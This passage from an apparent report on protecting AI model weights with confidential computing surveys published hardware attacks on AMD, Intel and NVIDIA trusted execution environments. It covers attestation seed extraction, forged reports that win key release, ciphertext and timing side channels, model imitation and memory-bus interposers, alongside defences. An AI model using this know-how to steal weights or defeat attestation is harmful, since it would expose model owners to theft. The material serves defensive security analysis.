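| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Zen 3–5 | Hypervisor during set-up | Secrecy, integrity | Firmware update available |
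| StackWarp | January 2026 | Zen 3–5 | Hypervisor on a shared core | Integrity | Microcode since July 2025; report shows it |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Tested on Zen 5; AMD fixed Zen 3–5 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | All three | Firmware since late 2025; report shows it |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Zen 4, Zen 5 | Hypervisor | All three | Firmware since late 2025; AMD lists no value that shows it |
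| Seed extraction | May 2026 | Zen 3 (EPYC Milan) | Administrator rights and old firmware | Attestation | None for chips already sold |

"All three" means secrecy, integrity and attestation. EntrySign exploited a weak signature check on microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor. AMD says a CVM can check its attestation report to confirm that the fix is installed.

### How researchers extracted the seed of AMD's attestation keys

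A firmware fix helps the model's owner only if the key-release service can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. An administrator can reinstall old firmware, so a machine running old firmware must not be able to sign a report that lists a newer version. AMD's older SEV processors signed reports with one fixed key per chip, so someone who stole that key through a flaw in old firmware could sign reports listing any version.

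SEV-SNP therefore ties the signing key to the firmware version, a number from 0 to 255. Each chip has a secret 256-bit seed burned into its fuses. Simplified to one layer of firmware, the chip computes

seed(255) = value in the fuses

seed(v) = H(seed(v + 1))

where H is a hash function. Version 4 of the firmware gets the fuse value after 251 rounds of hashing, and version 3 gets it after 252. Firmware can compute the seeds of older versions by hashing further, but it can't run the hash backwards to reach a newer one. Whoever breaks version 3 is stuck with keys for version 3 and below, which a careful verifier rejects. The scheme fails only if someone obtains the value in the fuses.

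Shen and Qin obtained it on an EPYC 7413, a processor from the EPYC 7003 series (codenamed Milan), which was the first to support SEV-SNP. The attack runs entirely in software and combines two flaws.

The MilanLaunchy flaw lets an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. Milan's built-in start-up code checks AMD's signature on encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. An attacker who interferes with the decryption key can therefore make correctly signed old firmware decrypt into different code. AMD responded in 2021 by no longer shipping encrypted firmware and by raising the version number. Shen and Qin consider that response cryptographically sound, because an attacker who goes back to the old firmware gets only the seed for the lowest version.

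The flaw they call BadFuse removes that limit. Once the start-up code has loaded the seed, the chip blocks reading the fuses but not writing to them. The researchers found two independent ways to use write access to recover the seed. One makes the chip accept the attacker's firmware as version 255, and that firmware receives the fuse value itself. In the other, the attacker works out the seed from how the signing key changes when the fuses change. With the seed, the researchers could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. Earlier researchers had needed physical access to the machine to extract the seed.

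### What patches can and cannot repair on Milan

AMD can't repair MilanLaunchy on existing chips because the flawed code is part of the silicon. Milan also accepts old versions of the firmware that this code loads. *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a brief from AMD, describes the attack as a legacy one that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is "not possible on modern firmware". That is true of a machine that keeps running modern firmware, but here the attacker chooses the firmware. The brief doesn't mention the fuse flaw, which Shen and Qin reported to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that no action seemed necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits an already public flaw.

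The two flaws together have a new effect, although this reply treats them as one old problem. Until 2026, a verifier could protect itself by requiring up-to-date firmware, but an attacker who has the seed can now meet that requirement from any machine. Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the fuses, removing the option to install a custom key, and making signing keys depend on the firmware's contents. These changes are mostly for future chips.

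Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin didn't test whether the fuses on these chips are writable. AMD (2026) says that one of the BreakFAST flaws could allow arbitrary code to run on the chips' Secure Processor, so an attacker who exploited it on an unpatched machine could try writing to the fuses in the same way.

The result on Milan is severe for key release. A customer's administrator who extracts the seed from one of the customer's own servers can forge a report with the approved measurements and receive the key to the weights, as with any stolen signing key. With the seed, however, the forged report can also claim the latest firmware version. No CVM has to run. Also requiring GPU evidence would probably not help, because the administrator could pass on a report from a genuine GPU attached to a machine they control.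 AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with their own keys, but delivery of those keys relies on the chip's signing key, so they give no independent protection.

A list of accepted chips keeps out an outsider who bought a Milan server elsewhere, but not a customer whose own chips are on the list. An owner who distrusts the customer is safest refusing every Milan processor, which is possible because AMD's certificates identify the processor generation. AMD could impose the same policy on everyone by revoking the certificates, but this would also cut off honest users, and AMD's brief doesn't mention revocation.

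### What a model thief would gain

The administrator already controls the disk that holds the encrypted model, so extracting its 32-byte AES-256 key can be enough to steal the model. The attacker doesn't have to copy 70 GB out of the CVM.

Attacks that switch on debug mode after the broker has sent the key would give a thief the most access, because the host can then read the key from the CVM's memory. Fabricked and BreakFAST both do this. They also let the host write to that memory, so a malicious administrator could replace the system prompt or the inference code without changing the weights. RMPocalypse gives comparable access.

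A forged measurement takes effect earlier, at key release. In the refused launch described above, the broker withheld the key because the altered image's hash had changed. On a machine vulnerable to Fabricked, the report would show the approved hash, so the broker would release the key to the altered image.

WeSee and BadAML give an attacker control of the guest's kernel, and with it access to the weights in both the CVM and the GPU. Heckler and CacheWarp are less useful against a well-built image, because they defeated login programs and NVIDIA's rules for self-hosted models exclude interactive login. A thief would have to find a similar weakness in the inference server. StackWarp corrupts a running program, which might be enough for a saboteur, but a thief would need to turn that corruption into a leak.

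None of these experiments copied a model. The researchers worked on test CVMs, cryptographic libraries and login programs, and the attacks on the chip's internal network did not involve the GPU. An attacker would have to do much more to steal a model using StackWarp or the login attacks. Fabricked, BreakFAST and the seed extraction would leave little more to do, because they give the attacker either full access to the CVM's memory or a report that the broker accepts. The attacker would then have to find the key in memory or receive it from the broker, and decrypt the model file.

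### Patches and the case for the defence

AMD has fixed nearly all of the chip flaws in the table, often before they became public. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company sent manufacturers fixes for server processors between 26 November and 15 December, and the public notice followed in April 2026. The notice gives the version numbers that prove a machine has the fix. On Milan, for example, the SEV firmware must report version 29 or higher. A key-release service that requires these minimum versions would refuse unpatched machines, except on Milan, where the seed extraction defeats the check.

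The model's owner has to enforce minimum firmware versions, because a customer who wants to copy the model has no reason to install updates. But if the owner enforced a new minimum immediately, honest customers would lose access to the model until their server manufacturers released updates that include AMD's fix.

The fixes for BreakFAST are harder to enforce. They came in the same firmware packages as the fixes for Fabricked, but AMD's BreakFAST notice no longer lists the attestation values that identified patched machines. AMD removed them on 24 September 2026, and the notice gives no reason. An owner can still demand the values for Fabricked, but can't be sure that they also prove the BreakFAST fixes are installed.

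AMD's severity scores are lower than the researchers' descriptions suggest. On a scale up to 10, AMD gave Fabricked 5.9, StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6 depending on the version of the scale, and one of the BreakFAST flaws 8.5. Scores fall when an attack requires administrator rights. This makes sense for ordinary software, where an administrator already controls everything, but in confidential computing the administrator is the expected attacker, so a model's owner can learn little from a low score. AMD describes Fabricked as a threat to a guest's integrity, but the researchers also read the guest's memory.

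A TEE still makes theft harder. Specialists needed months or years of work on undocumented hardware to find these flaws, and they reported them to the manufacturer before publishing. Without a TEE, an administrator could copy the weights from memory with standard tools and no special skill. With a CVM on current firmware, the administrator must find an unpatched flaw or exploit a known one before the owner raises the minimum firmware version. Many administrators who would copy a file if it were easy would not attempt this.

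These attacks take less skill once their code is public. Schlüter and colleagues published their code, including the 226 lines that switch on debug mode, and Shen and Qin published the source code of their complete attack. An administrator with an affected machine can start from that code instead of repeating the research. AMD is also still disclosing flaws. Its February 2026 bulletin lists more ways for a host to damage the integrity of a CVM's memory, though it gives them low severity scores.

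Whether this protection is enough depends on how long the weights stay valuable and how quickly the owner reacts to each new flaw. A patch protects only later launches, so an administrator who copied the weights before the patch still has them.

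## Leaks through ciphertext, timing and traffic

A side-channel attacker learns from a CVM only by watching it, and the CVM may be working exactly as designed. The earlier attacks on the fourth premise altered memory, settings or firmware, and AMD could patch most of them, but it leaves most of the defence against side channels to software developers. After researchers published a toolkit for measuring such leaks on SEV-SNP, AMD replied in its bulletin *SNPeek* that everything they had shown was already known and outside its threat model.

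A watcher may want the architecture, the weights or the decryption key. The architecture fits in a short configuration file and often resembles a published design. It isn't enough to run the model, but *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes learning it as a necessary step before stealing the weights. The weights take up 70 GB in the earlier example, and a thief needs nearly all of them. The key is only 32 bytes and decrypts every weight.

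### What repeated ciphertext reveals

AMD's deterministic memory encryption can leak information when a program writes to the same address more than once. Suppose a program in a CVM stores a yes-or-no value, padded with zeros to fill a 16-byte block, and always at one address. The host can't decrypt the block, but on many machines it can read the ciphertext after each write:

| Write | Value in the CVM | Ciphertext the host sees |
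|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 9f3a… |
| Second | 1 | 41c7… |
| Third | 1 | 41c7… |
| Fourth | 0 | 9f3a… |

The host can tell that the value stayed the same at the third write and returned to the original at the fourth. If it also knows that the program always starts by storing a 0, it can match both ciphertexts to their values and read every later write. In a white paper for developers, AMD (2022) describes the same inference and confirms that it doesn't require the encryption key.

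This dictionary works at only one address, because the encryption also depends on the address. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) gets around this limit. The hypervisor can ask the processor to move a CVM's pages, and the processor encrypts them again for the new address. The hypervisor can therefore put a known block and a secret block at the same address in turn, and if their ciphertexts match, so do their contents. *Heracles* uses this to test guesses about kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords. It can also test single bytes instead of whole blocks, but this depends on how the victim's program accesses its memory.

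### Why keys leak more easily than weights

A dictionary is useful only if the block has few possible values. If a model stores its weights in four bits each, a block holds 32 of them. Each weight has 16 possible values, so the number of possible blocks is

16³² = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Real weights cluster around zero, so not all of these are equally likely. But even if each weight carried only 2.5 bits of information, 2⁸⁰ likely blocks would remain. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all for one block would take about 38 million years, and the 70 GB model has more than four billion blocks. The weights also don't change after loading, so the host has no sequence of writes to compare.

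Models with many zeros are an exception. If a developer sets 90% of the weights to zero at random and stores the zeros like any other weight, about 3.4% of blocks contain only zeros. An attacker who recognises the ciphertext of an all-zero block learns where these blocks are, but not the values of the remaining weights. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses sparsity, the presence of many zeros in the data, to exploit ciphertext side channels.

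A 32-byte key fills two blocks and is just as hard to guess while it sits in memory. It becomes vulnerable when a program processes it one bit at a time. AMD gives the example of an elliptic-curve signature, in which the program swaps two stored values if the next bit of the key is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Programmers can write this step in constant time, so that it takes equally long and touches the same memory in both cases. But the ciphertext of the two values changes only after a swap, so an observer can work out the key by noting which steps change the ciphertext.

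*CipherLeaks* (2021) broke constant-time cryptography on AMD's processors by reading ciphertext. AMD responded by adding a feature that scrambles a CVM's registers with a new value each time they are stored in memory. This protects the registers but not the rest of memory, so *CipherH*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, introduced a tool that searches cryptographic code for the remaining leaks.

If the CVM's cryptographic library leaks the private half of the transport key in this way, the host can decrypt a recording of the broker's message and use the model key inside it to decrypt the model. Researchers have also extracted key material from AMD's CVMs by reading the processor's power meter from software. AMD says SEV-SNP can be set to deny the hypervisor access to the meter.

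### HyperTheft

A model's intermediate results change with every input, but individual values often repeat. ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each result, turns every negative number into 0, so different inputs often write the same value to the same address. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that these repetitions carry enough information to imitate a model.

They trained a second network to turn a record of repeated ciphertexts into weights for a substitute model that does the same job as the victim. They didn't try to recover the original weights, because the repetitions reveal only part of them and a few wrong values among millions can ruin a network. They trained the second network on their own models, which did different tasks from the victim's. The attacker needed to know only what type of input the victim took, such as photographs or chest X-rays, and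 whether it sorted inputs into classes or predicted a number. Watching the victim run once was enough to copy a model that chose between two classes.

The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report accuracies of 77% to 97%, for victims that mostly scored between 90% and 98%. Results were worse on harder tasks. When sorting photographs into ten classes, a small substitute was right 68% to 73% of the time. Combining the votes of 21 substitutes raised accuracy to between 91% and 94%, close to the victim's. The researchers recovered none of the original weights directly, but obtaining a model that behaves nearly the same is also extraction, and they achieved this for these small classifiers.

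The substitutes could also help a saboteur. When the attacker knew the victim's architecture, 93% to 99% of the weights that mattered most in the substitute also mattered most in the victim. Someone who could flip bits in memory would then know which weights to target. The researchers tested only the choice of targets and didn't flip any bits inside a TEE.

The evidence is limited, partly because the researchers simulated the recordings of individual writes for the smaller models. The tool for making these recordings did not yet run with the firmware that their SEV-SNP machine needed. For the largest type, a vision transformer, they used a real recording tool but attacked only the attention layers, assuming that the owner would leave the rest unprotected.

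The attack is also hard to extend to a large language model. It needs one substitute and at least one observed run for each class, and a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may have 100,000 entries. In a CVM with a confidential GPU, nearly all the intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, which the host can't read. HyperTheft is therefore mainly a threat to owners who run small models on AMD processors without a GPU.

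### Ciphertext hiding

AMD's Zen 5 processors let an operator block the host from reading ciphertext. The host sees only a constant value instead, according to Christopherson's (2025) message to the Linux kernel's developers. Paolo Bonzini, who maintains Linux's hypervisor, accepted the feature for version 6.18. Yuan and colleagues note that Intel's TDX already returned zeros when other software tried to read a CVM's memory.

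Ciphertext hiding should stop a host from building dictionaries, recording traces for HyperTheft and comparing blocks as in *Heracles*, since all three require reading the ciphertext. It doesn't stop someone who taps the memory modules. It is also an opt-in setting of the hypervisor, which the attacker controls, so the owner benefits only if the key-release service refuses machines that can't prove the setting is on. Turning it on has little downside, but it divides the limited supply of CVM identifiers between two generations of AMD's technology, so an operator who runs many CVMs has to plan for it.

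### Instruction timing and memory access

Even when the ciphertext is hidden, the host can still time a program and see which parts of memory it uses. Park and colleagues recovered model architectures from Intel's SGX this way. They interrupted the protected program after nearly every instruction and measured how long each one took. Different kinds of layer call different functions, and each function has a recognisable sequence of timings. The method identified architectures with 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% accuracy for models built with three common software libraries. The attacker had to know which library and version the victim used, and be able to send inputs to the model.

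This doesn't reveal the weights, because a network normally multiplies all its weights in the same order whatever their values are. Activation functions such as ReLU can break this pattern if the program runs different code, or looks up different table entries, for different values. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports an attack on SGX that exploited this to recover all the weights of a network's first layer with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight.

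The principle is simple. If a neuron computes wx + b and the program changes its behaviour when the result passes a known threshold, an attacker who varies x can find the input at which that happens. Two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, crossed at inputs x₁ and x₂, give the weight:

w = (t₂ − t₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

This works only if the attacker can choose x freely. Users of a language model choose words, which the model replaces with fixed lists of numbers, so they have much less control over the first layer's input. The number of queries also grows with the number of weights. At 20 queries per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need 1.4 trillion, even if the method worked beyond the first layer.

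A language model's memory accesses are more likely to leak users' prompts than its weights. A program turns text into tokens by looking up words in tables, and the text determines which entries it reads. According to AMD's bulletin *TDXRay*, researchers have traced the memory accesses of CVMs on Intel's TDX down to single cache lines, usually 64 bytes. AMD again treats such leaks as outside its threat model. They matter to customers who want private answers, but an owner who only wants to protect the weights can mostly ignore them.

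### Traffic between CPU and GPU

Encryption hides the contents of messages between the CVM and its GPU but not their existence, size or timing. Gu and colleagues measured what remains visible on an H100 in confidential mode, starting with the commands that NVIDIA's driver sends to the processor that manages the GPU. They extracted the codes of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit and used them to label the messages they captured inside the CVM. They then looked at the same messages from the host.

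The host couldn't read the commands, but each had a readable header with a sequence number and a length. When a command was too long for one slot in the queue, its length was often enough to identify its type. The host could also find the queue easily, because the table that lists the queue's location begins with the table's own address. A host can therefore follow the driver's activity.

Timing also let the attacker tell large transfers from small ones. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's managing processor over the whole life of a CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but times for the smaller sizes were similar. These transfers carried the driver's own data. The weights travel through CUDA, which the study couldn't assess. The purpose of the 1,042 open register positions also remains unknown.

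The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommended encrypting the headers and either making every transfer take the same amount of time or adding random delays. Model owners can't make these changes because much of the software and firmware involved is NVIDIA's closed-source code.

None of this gave the researchers any weights or a model's architecture. But a host can probably infer some facts about a model from the amount of encrypted traffic. If 70 GB of ciphertext crosses to the GPU at start-up, the model is about 70 GB. The serving program that Asad and Grunseid tested sent about 185 commands for each generation step, so a host that could count them could estimate the length of an answer. Without encryption, a host could learn much more. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed whole networks by monitoring the memory and PCIe buses.

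### Neighbours on the same machine

Other customers can also observe a model, even though they have far fewer rights than the host. On a server with several GPUs, each customer often gets their own, but the GPUs share the CPU's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a program on one GPU that repeatedly read its own data from that memory and timed the reads. When a model on another GPU wrote to the same memory, the reads slowed down, and they stayed slow for as long as the model was generating text.

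From these delays, the researchers estimated the length of each answer with a correlation of 0.99, for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy (the average over refusals and answers) of up to 95.5%, but only if the model's refusals were shorter than its answers. The attack works only when a model constantly moves data between GPU and CPU memory, for example because it is too big for the GPU. It revealed nothing useful on a production system with short bursts of traffic, and even in favourable conditions it failed on about a third of newly started models.

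Operators can also split a single NVIDIA GPU into isolated partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that on the GH200, a chip that combines an NVIDIA CPU and GPU, the partitions still share the driver that moves data to the GPU and the counters that determine when it moves. By timing these moves, a program in one partition could identify which language model was running in another with about 90% accuracy or better, and estimate the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6. NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share its NVLink connections. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared connection.

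| Study | Victim's hardware | Recovered | TEE in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | AMD processors | Substitute models | Yes, with some simulated traces |
| Park and colleagues | Intel SGX | Architecture | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | H100 with SEV-SNP | Headers, rough transfer sizes | Yes, CPU and GPU |
| Song and colleagues | Separate NVIDIA GPUs | Answer length, refusals | None described |
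| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Partitions of a GH200 | Model identity, token count | None described |

Neither timing study shows that the leak survives confidential mode. The GH200's CPU doesn't support confidential computing, and confidential mode would keep a neighbour off the GPU anyway. The result for separate GPUs is more worrying because confidential mode relies on a staging buffer in the CPU's memory, whose delays Song and colleagues measured. Encrypting the data wouldn't hide those delays.

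Both teams also used the delays to send messages between two cooperating programs. An attacker who had placed a program inside a CVM could use such a channel to send secrets out. At the 20 bits per second that Song and colleagues achieved, sending a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds and sending 70 GB of weights would take almost 900 years. The faster channel on the GH200, at about 8,500 bits per second, would still take two years to send the weights.

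### Defences and their costs

Keys are the easiest secrets to protect. Constant-time code hides them from anyone measuring time or memory access, and established cryptographic libraries largely provide it. To hide repeated ciphertext, AMD suggests adding 8 random bytes to every 8 bytes of secret data, so that each write produces different ciphertext. This doubles the memory needed, which is trivial for a 32-byte key. For larger data, combining each 128-byte piece with a fresh 16-byte random value adds only 12.5%. A program can also write its results to a new address each time, which requires extra copying.

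Padding the weights would increase their size from 70 GB to 140 GB with almost no benefit, because their blocks are already hard to guess. Intermediate results are harder to protect because a model writes so many of them. Yuan and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to each result before storing it, and expect that developers may have to adjust training to preserve accuracy. They did not test this.

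A dedicated machine has no other customers on it, but a cloud customer has to pay for capacity that nobody else can use. Song and colleagues found a cheaper alternative for servers with several processors. When they placed the two customers on different memory controllers, the delay fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. An operator can do this only if the server has enough separate controllers for its customers.

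Dedicated hardware doesn't help a model owner whose model runs in a customer's own server room. The servers there are usually dedicated already, but the host belongs to the customer, whom the owner distrusts. The owner has to rely on the image and the key-release policy instead. The image should contain cryptographic code that someone has checked for ciphertext leaks, and the policy should release keys only to processors that hide ciphertext and deny the host access to the power meter.

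## Attackers with physical access to the machine

A processor can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone who opens the server and connects equipment to its wires. The claim's fifth premise is that someone with physical access to the hardware cannot cross the protected boundary either. In a cloud data centre, guards and locked racks keep most people away from the machine. When a model runs on a customer's own premises, the customer controls access to the machine, and the model's owner does not trust the customer.

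Memory encryption stops simple thefts. Someone who steals the server, or removes a memory module and reads what is left on it, gets only ciphertext. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes TDX and SEV-SNP as protecting against such passive attacks but explicitly excluding interposers. Since 2024, several research teams have used cheap equipment to attack the connection between processor and memory on running machines.

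### TEE.fail

An interposer between a memory module and its socket can record all the traffic between them. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000 and pointed out that memory addresses leave the processor unencrypted. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the first interposer to work against TEEs on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and ordinary soldering tools, and disclosed their results in October 2025.

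The equipment records only one memory channel, and Intel's protection needs a server with at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels. The attacker therefore also has to control the host's operating system, to make the target data pass through the recorded channel at a known time. A customer's administrator already has that control. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that the attack takes three minutes.

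On Intel machines, the attack targeted the Provisioning Certification Key, the processor's key for certifying its attestation key. A small Intel program uses this key inside an SGX enclave, and the program's data passes through main memory.

The key is encrypted, but the program's table lookups reveal it while the program computes a signature. The program fills a table with precomputed values, then works through the key a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each group of bits. If it handles four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit key takes 64 lookups. Because the encryption is deterministic, Chuang and colleagues could build a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and recognise which one the program fetched. They needed to observe only one signing operation.

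The server ran current firmware, and Intel's attestation status for it was "UpToDate". Requiring a minimum firmware version, which defeats many of the software attacks, therefore doesn't help against this one.

### How one stolen key undermines key release elsewhere

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. A thief can forge such a report on an ordinary computer and receive the key that decrypts the weights.

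The thief can open a different processor from the one that runs the model. If a key-release service accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will accept a key taken from a second-hand server kept elsewhere, so guards around the real deployment can't prevent the attack. The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted model. A customer's administrator has one on disk, but an outsider would have to obtain one. The key theft is also hard to notice, because the attacked processor keeps working normally.

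GPU attestation didn't stop the attack either. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and it passed verification while they ran a notebook server and a front end for a language model without any TEE. The link between the GPU's and CPU's reports depends on a value that software in the CVM puts into the CPU's report, so whoever forges that report can choose the value. A thief who gets the weights this way can load them on an ordinary GPU without breaking NVIDIA's protection.

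AMD's attestation keys are less exposed to this method. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker with an interposer can extract attestation keys that are kept in main memory, as they are on SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM, and the processor's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this. A model could be at risk if the CVM uses its transport key in a similar calculation. But on the older Milan processors, an administrator can steal the seed of AMD's attestation keys with software alone, as described earlier.

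Protecting Intel's signing program wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants all share one master key. They could use the private key to obtain the master key, so an attack on one server exposed the whole network.

A model's owner faces a similar problem because every customer receives the same weights, even if each copy has its own encryption key. Suppose an owner ships a model to 50 customers, and each site has an independent 1% chance per year of a successful theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then

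1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

One theft is enough, so the least guarded site largely determines how safe the model is.

### Attacks that read memory and attacks that change it

TEE.fail followed WireTap, the same group's attack on older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap also cost less than $1,000 and extracted an SGX attestation key. Both attacks are passive, meaning the equipment records traffic without altering it. Active attacks change what the processor reads or writes, and a group at KU Leuven in Belgium has worked on three of them.

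The first, BadRAM, became public in 2024 and exploits a small chip on each memory module that records the module's size. A false record makes the processor use addresses that don't really exist, which lead to the same memory cells as genuine ones. The Record's *BadRAM* quotes one of the researchers as saying that AMD's security technology assumes there are no such duplicates. SEV-SNP's ownership table protects a page only under its genuine address, so the host can reach the page through the duplicate. The attack costs about $10 and doesn't always require opening the machine, because software can rewrite the size record on some modules whose makers failed to lock it.

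AMD and Intel responded by having machines check for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM gets past that check with an interposer that behaves normally during start-up. The interposer then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works on DDR4, and KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros.

DDR5 blocks this redirection because its commands have a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which drops chosen writes before they reach the memory, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159, excluding development and assembly. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

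| Attack | Year | Memory | Type | Cost | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Modules with a rewritable size record | Active, no interposer | About $10 | SEV-SNP integrity and attestation |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Active | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP secrecy and integrity |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys in an SEV-SNP machine |
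| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts | TDX isolation and attestation; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

DDRop did the most damage on TDX. Intel's TDX module keeps encrypted page tables that determine which memory each CVM can reach, and it clears every new table before use. The interposer dropped those clearing writes, so the table kept entries the attacker had prepared. This let an attacker-controlled CVM read and write any address in the server's memory.

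The attacker's next options depend on TDX's integrity mode. In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues overwrote the control data of another CVM. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the control data, leaving the attestation status unchanged. If the victim is serving a model, the copy would include the inference code and any decryption key still in memory.

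The stronger mode protects other CVMs from this, but it doesn't protect the broker. The attacker can replace an altered image's recorded measurement with the approved one, as Fabricked did on AMD processors, and so get the key. AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a simple software patch for DDRop isn't feasible, and that DDRop's effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

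An attacker using DDRop needs only one brief visit to install the interposer, and then works entirely through software. The attacker could break in at the customer's site, but De Meulemeester and colleagues also list staff with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and law enforcement demands for access.

### The chipmakers' position

The chipmakers don't regard these results as failures of their products. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a paper it had published in 2021. Intel says the current encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access, so it didn't plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

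AMD also treats physical attacks as outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for this reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to researchers who used physical access to the motherboard. AMD treated BadRAM differently, and its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* gives the attack a catalogue number and a medium severity of 5.3 out of 10. This is consistent with AMD's scope, because an administrator with an unlocked memory module could carry out BadRAM without touching the hardware.

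Fortanix and NVIDIA promise more for products built on these chips, telling model owners that even the machine's operator can't get at the model. Chuang and colleagues describe the same mismatch in other TEE applications. The chipmakers rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

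The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security but not every administrator. It is much harder to justify when a proprietary model runs on a customer's own machine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA also all promise less than the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition covers.

### Probing the GPU's own memory

The weights spend most of their time in GPU memory, which an interposer on a CPU memory module can't reach. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs controls access to this memory but doesn't encrypt it, and argues that encryption would slow every access too much. It concludes that someone who probes the hardware or bypasses the firmware could still recover the weights in plaintext.

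Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated probing the memory inside a working GPU's package. On an H100, the memory chips connect to the processor through 5,120 data lines inside the sealed package. If the GPU spread a 70 GB model evenly across these lines, each would carry about 14 MB of the weights, and an attacker who tapped 100 lines would get 2% of the model. Getting all of it would require tapping nearly every line while the GPU kept running. This is a strong practical barrier, though a well-funded laboratory might find a way around it.

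Cards with memory outside the package, such as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, are easier to tap. Their protection depends on whether their memory traffic encryption avoids the weaknesses that researchers exploited in CPU memory.

The demonstrated attacks that Jain and colleagues cite used easier methods. In one, an observer reconstructed a model exactly from recorded PCIe traffic. In another, a host with altered drivers copied the contents of GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks both attacks if the machine is working correctly.

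CloakLM is meant to add protection in case a thief still obtains a raw copy of the weights. Serving software normally stores weights in long continuous stretches, roughly in the order the model uses them, so even a raw copy reveals where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters their memory pages. It also shapes PCIe traffic to make copying slower and less useful. The software that runs the model has access to the real layout, and Jain and colleagues report near-normal speeds on Llama and Qwen models.

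Shuffling is much weaker than encryption because it leaves every weight in plaintext. If the pages were 2 MB each, a thief with a full copy of the 70 GB model would have to put about 35,000 pieces in order. The GPU has to read the pieces as the model needs them, so someone recording live traffic might recover the order from the timing. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as making theft harder rather than guaranteeing secrecy. CloakLM doesn't defend against an attacker who has taken over the host, hypervisor or firmware that serves the model, so it would make sense on a customer's premises only inside a CVM. Even there, an attacker who had used DDRop to read the CVM's memory could also read the layout.

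### Stronger memory encryption

Restoring the counters and integrity tree that Intel removed from SGX would address the main cause of these attacks and reveal dropped writes. A plain eight-byte counter for every 64-byte line would take up 12.5% of a server's memory, not counting the tags and the tree.

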